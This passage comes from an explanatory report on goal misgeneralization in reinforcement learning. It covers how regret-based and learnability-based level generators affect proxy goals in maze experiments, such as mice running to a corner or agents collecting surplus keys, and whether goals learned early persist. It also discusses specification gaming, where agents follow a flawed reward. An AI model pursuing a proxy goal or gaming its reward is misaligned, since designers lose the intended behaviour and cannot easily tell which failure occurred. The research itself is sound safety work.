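An average over random mazes can hide cheese positions where a mouse fails. To look for these, the experimenters took one maze and tested each mouse with the cheese in each of 122 squares. Mice trained with the more advanced methods, and those trained with a larger α, found the cheese in more of these squares. But some still did badly when the cheese was in certain squares.

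One possible cause at very low α is that ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. If a run found only 16 distinguishing mazes, their edited copies would contain at most 16 cheese positions outside the corner, and the mouse would have to generalize from these to the rest of the maze. The experimenters did not test this explanation, and their maps show only one run per setting and one wall layout.

The small number of runs is also a reason for caution about the main results. In the colour experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, some behaviours appeared in only about 1 agent in 500. If a regret-based method produced mice that pursued the proxy at that rate, eight runs would include no such mouse about 98% of the time. Even if the rate were 1 in 10, three runs would include none 73% of the time.

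### When the generator cannot move the cheese

The most informative experiments for designing generators varied what ACCEL's edits could do. Each version made 12 random edits to a level. In the table, "redraw" means putting the cheese in a random square with probability α and otherwise returning it to the corner, as in the original mix.

| Version of ACCEL | Effect of the edits on the cheese | Chance that a copy of a distinguishing level keeps the cheese out of the corner | Can produce distinguishing levels when α = 0 |
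|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | None | 1 | No |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of being a redraw | About 0.35 + 0.65α | No |
| Constant | The last edit is always a redraw | About α | No |
| Unrestricted | The last edit moves the cheese to a random square | Close to 1 | Yes |

The constant version did worse than the identity version, and the binomial version came in between. This fits the third column. At α = 0.001, the constant version returns the cheese to the corner in 999 out of 1,000 copies, so it can hardly build on a useful level it has found.

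With α = 0, only the unrestricted version could prevent the proxy goal. With either regret estimate, it filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even though its random generator never produced any. The other versions had no distinguishing levels to select or copy.

These results confirm that no selection rule can help with levels the generator cannot produce. The second theorem has the same limitation because its maximum covers only a given set of levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every level of that set, always going to the corner is a perfect minimax-regret policy for the set, and the theorem's guarantee does not extend to other mazes.

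A designer doesn't have to suspect a particular proxy to avoid this problem. In the original ACCEL experiments, the edits could move the goal as well as the walls because the goal's position was part of what defined a maze. The harder cases involve features that nobody thought to vary. For instance, if the simulator always draws the cheese in yellow, editing the layout won't show whether the mouse is looking for cheese or for anything yellow.

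However, the generator may not need to produce every kind of level the agent will meet. In another experiment, distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a small square region around the corner, but in the tests it could be anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods found and repeated the distinguishing levels, and in some cases the mice learned to find cheese throughout the maze. The result is encouraging, but most of the settings had only one run, and the theorem doesn't cover levels outside the generator's range.

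Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should also be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret, so the method could improve along with the agents it trains. The results for ACCEL support the part of this claim about searching. But even a better search can only find levels that the simulator can represent. The researchers mention learned models that generate whole environments as one way to widen the range. If such a model had learned from examples where the cheese was always in the corner, though, it might keep putting it there.

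For settings where no level available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, the paper mentions an agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, at some cost.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

The theory also assumes that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels. This was true in the experiments, where the mouse always earned its reward for reaching the cheese. In practice, designers are most likely to overlook reward mistakes in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not test it.

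Suppose the designers want the mouse to find the cheese but have checked the reward function only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. The table shows the regret a generator would calculate when the cheese is elsewhere, assuming it can find the best possible return under the reward function as written.

| Reward when the cheese is elsewhere | Regret of a mouse that seeks cheese | Regret of a mouse that goes to the corner | Behaviour that training favours |
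|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cheese (correct) | 0 | 1 | Seeking cheese |
| 1 for reaching the corner (wrong) | 1 | 0 | Going to the corner |
| No reward at all (wrong) | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Maximizing regret corrects a proxy goal when the reward is right, but in the second row, where the reward is wrong, it could create one. If 1% of random mazes have this error, a mouse that seeks cheese loses only 0.01 on average under domain randomization, so it might never change. A regret-maximizing generator would find the faulty mazes and train the mouse on them more often. If they came to make up half of training, the mouse would lose 0.5 on average and have a strong incentive to go to the corner instead.

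The mazes in the third row are less harmful. No policy can earn any reward in them, so their regret is 0 and the generator doesn't select them. But they also don't correct an agent that has already learned the proxy.

The minimax-regret guarantee still holds in all three rows, but only for the reward function as written. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and this function is wrong in a share w of deployment levels, a policy within ε of minimax regret could lose up to ε + w of what the designers wanted. With ε = 0.02 and w = 0.95, the loss could reach 0.97.

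*Goal Misgeneralization* classifies this as specification gaming, a different kind of failure in which the agent follows a flawed reward function. A mouse that runs to the corner could be showing either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, so the designers could not tell from its behaviour alone whether to fix the reward or change the training levels.

For future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and finding ways to encourage safe behaviour there. The generator could also help designers find mistakes in the reward. A mistake would affect training most in the levels the generator selects most often, so designers could check those first.

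## Keys and chests: when the regret estimate misleads the generator

In the cheese mazes, a generator could often estimate regret well enough by substituting the best return the mouse had achieved for the best possible return. In a third task, Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the same estimate did worse than domain randomization, and adapting the levels to the agent made the proxy goal more likely to persist.

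### A maze with too many keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze with keys and chests. The mouse picks up a key by stepping on it. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Each opened chest earns a reward of 1, and keys earn nothing. An attempt ends after 128 steps, or earlier if the mouse has opened as many chests as the numbers of keys and chests allow.

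Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Because keys are scarce, it usually helps to pick up every one, so a mouse that wants keys for their own sake behaves much like one that only wants to open chests. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. There the mouse needs only 3 keys, and fetching the other 7 delays opening the chests.

Matthew Barnett proposed a test of this kind in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built the first version. They trained agents in environments with twice as many chests as keys, according to a summary in *Institutional AI* (2026). When they reversed the proportions, the agents collected all the keys although only half were useful.

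The two kinds of level are harder to separate here than in the cheese mazes. Surplus keys may lie on the shortest route to the chests, and fetching two keys in one trip can be quicker than making two trips. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore classified levels only by the number of keys and chests.

The return lost by collecting surplus keys also varies a lot, and most of the possible loss comes from running out of time. A chest opened at step s adds 0.999^(s−1) to the return. Suppose a mouse could open the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, for a return of 2.89. If it collects all ten keys first and opens the chests at steps 80, 100 and 120, it gets 2.72, so its regret is only 0.17. But if the detour leaves time for just one chest, at step 110, it gets 0.90 and its regret is 1.99.

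### ACCEL does worse than random levels

Each mouse trained for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the cheese mazes. With domain randomization, the mice learned the true goal only if distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training. As in the cheese mazes, ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every nonzero share the experimenters tried. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization.

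This time, PLR⊥ and ACCEL raised the share of distinguishing levels in training only when they used exact regret.

To check whether the mice were pursuing the proxy, the experimenters recorded how many keys the mice carried in distinguishing levels, which have only three chests. A mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. Mice with low returns tended to carry more keys. They also did well in the ordinary levels, so lack of ability alone does not explain their low returns. This evidence is less direct than watching a mouse run to an empty corner, because carrying a few spare keys can be part of a good route.

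In these runs, ACCEL's edits could move keys and chests but not change their numbers. The unrestricted version here ended each series of edits by choosing between the two kinds of level with equal probability. It again filled its buffer with distinguishing levels, whichever way regret was calculated. A good estimate matters less in this version because about half of the edited copies have ten keys anyway.

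### Why the best return so far is a poor guide

The two calculations differ in one term:

estimated regret = best return ever achieved in the level − average return in the latest attempts

exact regret = best possible return in the level − average return in the latest attempts

The mouse can't achieve more than the best possible return, so in these mazes the estimate is never higher than the exact value. The estimate can be much lower if the mouse has never done well in the level.

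To calculate exact regret, a program finds the best route. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program tries all 21,600 combinations, using the shortest path between each pair of objects. This is possible only because the program has a full map and the task is simple.

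This example, which ignores discounting, shows how the estimate can rank two levels in the wrong order. In the level with ten keys, the mouse always spends so long on keys that it opens only one chest. In the level with three keys, it opens three chests in half of its attempts and two in the other half.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
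|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The level with ten keys ranks first by exact regret but last by estimated regret, so the generator may discard it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly explain their result by noting that chests are much rarer in the distinguishing levels, so a mouse is unlikely to get a high return there by chance.

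They suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage, because its edits multiply the levels that the estimate wrongly favours. If those levels have three keys, so do all the copies. Domain randomization, by contrast, keeps the share of distinguishing levels constant.

The same problem arises with the mouse that always runs to the corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse has never found it. The best return so far and the latest average are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. If the mouse finds the cheese by accident in 10% of its attempts, the best return becomes 1 and the average is 0.1, so the estimate is 0.9, which equals the true regret.

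The estimate therefore depends on whether the mouse has ever succeeded in that level. A mouse with a 10% success rate needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and a mouse with a 1% success rate needs about 230. A generator that drops levels after a few scores of 0 would usually drop the rarely solved ones before the mouse first succeeds.

### Other ways to estimate the best return

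One alternative is to train a new agent for each level and see how well it does. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that works this way. In the mouse example, a new agent trained only in a maze with the cheese at the bottom right would have no corner habit to unlearn, so its performance could reveal the true regret if it explored enough to find the cheese. But training an agent for every level takes a lot of computation, so if the total computation is fixed, better estimates mean fewer levels. PAIRED's antagonist needs less computation because one agent serves for all levels, but it may learn the same proxy as the protagonist.

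Another approach uses the critic's predictions of future reward. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduces a score called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which compares the highest return the critic predicted during an attempt with the reward the agent earned afterwards. If the critic predicted 0.9 at some point and the agent then earned nothing, the level gets a high score even though the agent never succeeded there.

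This could help expose a proxy goal. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level. If a mouse's critic likewise expected a reward near the corner, its prediction would be high as the mouse approached and would prove wrong when no cheese appeared. That error would raise the level's score and make the generator more likely to favor it, even though the critic was mistaken about where the reward was.

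However, the final version of MNA gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved, because an overoptimistic critic could otherwise give high scores to impossible levels. The rule also removes solvable levels that the mouse always fails because it goes to the corner.

The same paper tests these scores in mazes where the agent must sometimes find a key to unlock a door that blocks the way to the goal. Mazes that need a key are rare among random levels and require a skill that the others don't. PLR did extremely poorly with both older regret estimates and much better with MNA. These tests measured ability, so they don't show whether MNA would remove a proxy goal.

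### Learnability

Instead of improving the regret estimate, a generator can look for levels the agent solves some of the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score each level by its learnability,

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

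Rutherford and colleagues justify this formula intuitively: the agent can learn from a success with probability p, and its success rate can improve by at most 1 − p, so the product p(1 − p) roughly measures expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues had already shown that, for two simple kinds of learner, choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at the next training step. The formula also equals the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

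Rutherford and colleagues began by checking two common regret estimates in a simulation where a robot navigates using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The estimate based on the best return so far did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. The estimate based on better-than-predicted results correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered could rank as high as useful ones. They suspect the critic is the cause, because it has trouble predicting reward when the robot sees little of its surroundings.

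Their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), periodically tests the agent on random levels and stores those with the highest learnability. By default, it tests 5,000 levels and keeps 1,000. Each training batch is then half stored levels and half new random ones.

The researchers compared SFL with domain randomization and regret-based generators in four settings: navigation with one robot, navigation with several, standard grid mazes, and a set of grid tasks with varying rules. For most of the tests, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each agent's performance on the levels where it did worst. They reran the agent on those levels so that bad luck in the first test would not distort the result. SFL agents were the most robust in all four settings. With one robot, the methods did about equally well on average over all levels, so SFL's advantage there was on the levels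 where agents did worst.

A score close to exact regret also performed well. With one robot, Rutherford and colleagues removed every unsolvable level and selected from the rest by 1 − p, which matched SFL. Without the filter, the same score did badly because it favoured unsolvable levels. The problem therefore seems to be the estimates of regret, as it was in Keys and Chests.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels because of these results. SFL did less well in the mazes with a locked door. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* suggests that, in these mazes, a score based only on the final outcome misses too much of what happens during an attempt.

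### What learnability would do to the corner mouse

The table compares the scores for a mouse that always heads for the corner, given enough attempts to measure its success rate and, where this mouse can succeed, at least one success.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, hard maze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
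| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes found by accident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither estimated regret nor learnability helps if the mouse never finds the cheese in a level. If it finds the cheese in 10% of attempts, the level ranks first by estimated regret, but it ranks well behind the hard maze with the cheese in the corner by learnability.

SFL's default settings illustrate the effect. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of random levels, or 50 out of 5,000, and the mouse finds it in 10% of attempts at each. If at least 1,000 other levels have higher learnability, none of the 50 enters the store. The mouse then meets distinguishing levels only in the random half of its training, so these levels' share of training falls from 1% to 0.5%. A learnability-based generator could thus be worse than domain randomization while the mouse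 still has many ordinary mazes to master.

Later, the mouse may solve nearly all the ordinary mazes, bringing their learnability below 0.09. All 50 distinguishing levels could then enter the store, making up 5% of it, and their share of training would rise to 3%. As the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese in these levels approached 0.5, their scores would increase further. This recovery would not begin if the mouse never found the cheese by accident.

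These figures are calculated from the scoring rule, not measured in an experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They thought it might help to the extent that it makes the agent spend more of its training in distinguishing levels. No later test of this with a known proxy appears to have been published.

Keys and Chests would need a different formula, because the mouse may open only some of the chests, so there is no single success rate. For such tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns from repeated attempts. If a mouse collects too many keys and opens exactly one chest every time, its returns have a variance of 0, so a generator using this score would also overlook the level.

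### When the generator gets stuck on regret that cannot fall

Even exact regret can mislead a generator if the agent can't see everything it needs to know. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. In their main example, the generator can choose between ordinary mazes and two T-shaped ones. The goal is on the left in one T-maze and on the right in the other, but the agent can't tell which one it is in. It earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one.

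In the two T-mazes, the agent can do no better than guess, and guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in each T-maze, and training can't reduce it in both. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so the regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing an ordinary maze.

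Learnability might not solve this problem. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25 however long the agent trains. SFL would still give the agent some practice in ordinary mazes through the random half of its batches.

Minimax regret can't choose between an agent that guesses in T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze and one that guesses in T-mazes and solves none. The largest regret is 1 for both. Beukman and colleagues therefore refine the objective by applying it repeatedly:

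1. Find a policy that minimizes the largest regret, along with the levels that the generator chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Let the generator choose only from the remaining levels, and minimize the largest regret there without changing the fixed behaviour.
4. Repeat until the generator has chosen every level.

Each round provably keeps the original minimax-regret guarantee without increasing the largest regret over the remaining levels. The policy may still fall short of the best possible result in those levels because step 2 restricts what it can do in situations that look the same.

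The ReMiDi algorithm approximates these steps with a series of PLR⊥ buffers, training on each for a fixed time. When filling a later buffer, it rejects levels that the agent can't distinguish from earlier ones, and it updates the policy only on the parts of an attempt that the agent can tell apart from those earlier levels.

In the T-maze experiment, PLR⊥ with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi went on to train on ordinary mazes and did better. In a second experiment, the generator could blindfold the agent. PLR⊥ blindfolded its agent nearly all the time. That agent still solved many of the test mazes, but fewer than the ReMiDi agent.

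The clearest difference came from a game with 64 levers. The correct lever earns 1 and any other loses 1, but both amounts are ten times larger if the generator hides the answer. Guessing then loses about 9.7 on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret can't exceed 2. PLR⊥ almost never trained on visible answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. The ReMiDi agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible, and did no worse than PLR⊥'s agent when it was hidden.

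Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots on a mixture of walking and guessing an arbitrary action. When tested on walking, the robots trained with ReMiDi had average returns between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 for those trained with PLR⊥.

ReMiDi's developers designed all these tasks to contain regret that the agent could not remove, and they say such regret had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and tasks become more complex. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations and actions are possible in a given set of levels, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

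### A proxy that never reaches the top of the list

None of these experiments included a proxy goal, but the same reasoning applies when there is one. Suppose a generator can choose between T-mazes with hidden cheese, where the regret is always 1, and ordinary mazes with visible cheese, where finding the cheese earns 0.9.

| Mouse | Regret in T-mazes | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere | Largest regret |
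|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, otherwise goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, otherwise seeks cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both mice satisfy minimax regret. A generator that always picks the levels with the highest regret keeps choosing T-mazes, so the corner mouse never trains on the levels that would correct it. The theorem about minimax regret doesn't rule this out, because its bound includes an extra term for partly hidden levels. If the mouse is later used only in ordinary mazes, that term is 1, and the bound permits the whole loss of 0.9.

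The mouse can be competent at reaching the corner only if it learned to get around ordinary mazes before the generator stopped using them, or in some other stage of training. Otherwise it would probably do badly everywhere, as the PLR⊥ agents did in the T-maze experiment, and that would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

Proxies that lose little reward are the most likely to be neglected this way. In the earlier example from Keys and Chests, a mouse that collected every key but still opened all the chests had a regret of only 0.17. A generator that used exact regret would normally reach such levels once the mouse had mastered those with higher regret. But if enough other levels to fill the buffer kept an estimated regret of 0.5 that no policy could reduce, the generator would keep choosing them over the levels that could correct the key-collecting habit.

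The refined objective could restore the missing practice. After the first round, it would set the T-mazes aside, leaving the mazes with the cheese outside the corner with the highest remaining regret. The mouse could then learn to seek the cheese without changing how it behaves in T-mazes. This works only if the mouse can tell the two kinds of maze apart. The generator's regret estimate must also capture the remaining regret. An estimate based on the mouse's best return would miss it if the mouse had never found the cheese.

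## Coloured objects in sequence: do goals learned early persist?

A generator that adapts to the agent also sets the order in which the agent sees levels. Many generators start with easy levels, as POET did with flat ground, and make them harder as the agent improves. If the same proxy goal earns reward in all the easy levels, the agent may already be pursuing it when it first meets a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal.

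Whether agents keep an early goal seems to depend on what the later levels contain. In experiments by Brown and Young, agents kept pursuing objects that had appeared in an earlier stage of training but not in the later one. In mazes where an early habit repeatedly reduced reward, agents usually gave it up. Neither set of experiments used an adaptive generator, so any conclusion about such generators is an inference.

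### One goal after another

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes that contained an object to reach, such as a red cross. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million.

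To find out whether the agents were pursuing a colour or a shape, the experimenters put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, if any. They tested every pair from a set of 24 objects, for a total of 276 test environments, with 100 attempts in each. The set included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

The main analysis covers 108 agents. For a later predictive model, Brown and Young added 190 training pipelines in which a second, unrewarded object could be present, bringing the total to 298 agents.

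The agents' choices in the test mazes were largely coherent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to give each object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object an agent will choose. Scores fitted to an agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

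Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across all two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

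When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and blocked a preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

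### Predicting the preferences from the training

Brown and Young's predictive model, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers, which determine how much the agent values each feature. It works as follows:

1. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
2. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
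3. Simulated training adjusts the hidden numbers by gradient ascent to make the agent reach its goal more often. A bonus for randomness, weighted by a number τ, stops v from growing once it reaches 1/τ.
4. The next stage of training starts from the values that the previous stage produced.
5. The model predicts the agent's choices in the test mazes. An outer loop compares these predictions with the real choices and adjusts 57 settings that all the agents share.

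The shared settings include how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Without these cross-effects, and with enough training in each stage, a feature i of the goal gains

kᵢ · (1/τ − v) / Σ kⱼ

Here v is the goal's value at the start of the stage, kᵢ is the learning speed of feature i, and the sum covers the goal's two features. Each feature therefore gains a share of the value the goal still lacks.

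For a small example, let 1/τ be 3, let shapes learn twice as fast as colours, and start every value at 0.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond gives red a value of 1, so the red cross starts at 1 and needs only 2 more. A third of that goes to red and two thirds to the cross shape, which gains less than it would have alone. Because red has gained value and the diamond shape has lost none, the red diamond is now worth 3.67 and the red cross 3. The agent would therefore choose the diamond about 66% of the time, even though it trained on the cross last.

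The fitted learning speeds were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red has a higher speed than diamonds, which is consistent with the preferences of the agent trained on a red diamond.

Brown and Young measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. However, a version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. On average, which goals the agent had trained on mattered much more than their order.

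Each agent had only one training run, and all agents used the same network design and learning algorithm. No agent trained on more than two goals, whereas an adaptive generator may change the levels thousands of times.

### Stages within a single run

An agent can also pursue different goals in turn without any change in the level distribution. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained mice in a simplified version of the cheese mazes, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes according to the stated settings, or about a third according to a caption. In the rest, it could be anywhere.

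The mouse went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region by a direct route, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

The mouse's behaviour stayed much the same for long periods, then changed fairly suddenly between stages. In the second stage, the mouse can reach any cheese that is above it, to its left, or both. Counting the possible positions shows that it would succeed in all the corner levels and about 29% of the others. The cheese is in the corner 40% of the time, so the overall success rate would be about 58%.

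More than half of the levels in this run were distinguishing, yet the mouse still headed for the corner during one stage of training. In the mouse mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomization had taught the true goal with only about 10% distinguishing levels. So even if few agents have a proxy goal at the end of training, the others may have had one earlier.

The second stage didn't always appear. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of corner levels and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward is worth. When later rewards kept nearly all their value and 30% or 40% of episodes had the cheese in the corner, the mice went directly from the first stage to the third.

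### From simple policies to accurate ones

Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They study an idealized form of Bayesian learning, which maintains a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's parameters. After n attempts, this distribution favours the region of parameter settings with the lowest value of approximately

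n · G + λ · log n

where G is the average regret there and λ is the local learning coefficient, their measure of complexity.

The coefficient λ describes how precisely the parameters must be set to produce nearly the same regret. Halving the extra regret allowed shrinks the volume of suitable settings by a factor of roughly 2^λ. A policy with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

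Since n grows faster than log n, regret matters more as experience accumulates. A complex policy with lower regret overtakes a simple one when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

In a hypothetical example, the corner policy has a coefficient of 100 and the cheese policy 300, and the corner policy loses 1 point in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. If 20% of levels are distinguishing, the regrets differ by 0.2 and the switch comes after about 9,100 attempts. If 2% are distinguishing, it comes after about 117,000. A generator could therefore hasten the switch by making these levels more common or delay it by avoiding them.

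In 25 runs with the settings above, the average coefficient was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The coefficient rose sharply each time the stage changed, while regret fell, as the theory predicts.

The proof concerns idealized learning, not the gradient-based training that the mice received, and Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the two is unknown. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, although the mouse's behaviour barely changed. The coefficient therefore partly reflects how the network produces a behaviour, not just how complicated the behaviour is.

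### The levels that helped the mice leave the corner

In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for the starting positions that most affected this development. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part of the network would change if a given starting position became slightly more common. During the first stage, a small group stood out among the positions in which the mouse didn't reach the cheese. In every position in this group, the cheese was right beside the top-left corner and the mouse started along the wall on the other side of that corner.

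They then trained new mice without these levels. The share that reached the third stage by the end of training fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing the mirror-image levels at the opposite corner instead made little difference, with 89.0% reaching the third stage.

The group contains about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions and accounts for less than 0.1% of training episodes. One likely reason these positions matter is that a mouse drifting into the corner ends up next to the cheese, so it can find it by taking a single random step. A generator that left out these few levels could make the proxy harder to unlearn, even if it kept thousands of other distinguishing levels.

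The follow-up also tested whether the corner stage left lasting traces. At the end of training, runs that had gone through it still differed internally from runs that had skipped it. But the runs that had gone through it had also reached the third stage later. When the researchers compared runs 6,000 updates after each had reached that stage, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

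In another test, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to push the mouse away from the cheese. Some directions of travel were harder to disrupt than others, and this asymmetry lasted until the end of training. But it was stronger in runs that had skipped the corner stage, so it is hard to interpret as a remnant of the proxy.

### Removing a proxy's cue or putting it in the wrong place

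The mice dropped an early habit, while Brown and Young's agents kept theirs. A likely explanation is that the second stage of the coloured-object experiment usually gave the agents no reason to change. While an agent was training on red crosses with no other object in the maze, an attraction to blue diamonds did not reduce its reward. The mouse's corner was in every level, and going there when the cheese was elsewhere reduced the mouse's reward.

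Latent policy gradients can illustrate the difference with Cheese on a Dish. When two objects are present, the predicted chance of reaching the goal depends on the values of both. Simulated training then raises the goal's value and lowers the other object's.

Suppose that early levels always have the cheese on the dish, that the dish's value changes twice as fast as the cheese's, and that 1/τ is again 3. The table compares two ways of continuing:

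| Later levels | Value of cheese | Value of dish | Chance of choosing cheese over a separate dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Cheese with no dish | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Cheese and dish in different places | 3.4 | −0.8 | 98% |

These figures come from Brown and Young's equations with invented learning speeds, not from an experiment. They suggest that taking the dish away would teach the mouse to value cheese but would not remove its attraction to dishes. The mouse would do well in training but could still go to a dish when one reappeared.

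Some evidence supports applying the model to levels with two objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, its error in predicting the choices of agents trained with distractors was 0.154, about the same as its overall error.

Other results also suggest that the right levels can remove a proxy. By the end of training, 96 of the 105 mice in the follow-up's unaltered condition had reached the third stage. Longer training also weakened the dish proxy in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, though less when distinguishing levels were very rare.

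### How a generator might respond to an early proxy

An adaptive generator begins responding to a proxy as soon as the agent acquires it. Brown and Young observed that when an agent's goal changed, its reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. In some runs the reward didn't drop, because the new goal included a feature the agent had already learned to pursue. Blocking occurs under the same conditions, since the old preference already earns reward.

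A generator that selects mazes the agent can partly solve may favour such smooth transitions. As in the POET example, it could keep making harder mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the proxy would become more effective as the mouse's skill grew.

Learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, might help early on but fail later. A mouse that moves up or left at random, away from the outer walls, has a 6 in 16 chance of reaching cheese two squares up and two squares to the left. The level's learnability is about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, so practising there could help the mouse learn to notice the cheese.

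Once the mouse reaches the second stage and reliably goes up and left, it always succeeds at levels like this one and always fails when the cheese is below it or to its right. Apart from the effect of occasional random moves, both kinds of level then have a learnability of 0, but true regret stays high on the levels where the mouse fails.

The timing may also matter because of plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn as training continues (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). If this happened before the first distinguishing levels appeared, the agent might need many more of them to change its behaviour. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with such effects, but their model produces persistence and blocking without assuming any loss of learning ability.

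Avoiding easy levels could leave an agent less capable. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared training methods for simulated four-legged robots. On the easier random test levels, methods that included easy training levels were among the best for every robot, whether or not they selected levels during training. The benchmark measured ability rather than goals, but the results suggest keeping the easy levels and, from the start, varying the features that could become proxies. In the mouse mazes, that would mean short routes to cheese in many different places.

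### What a direct test would measure

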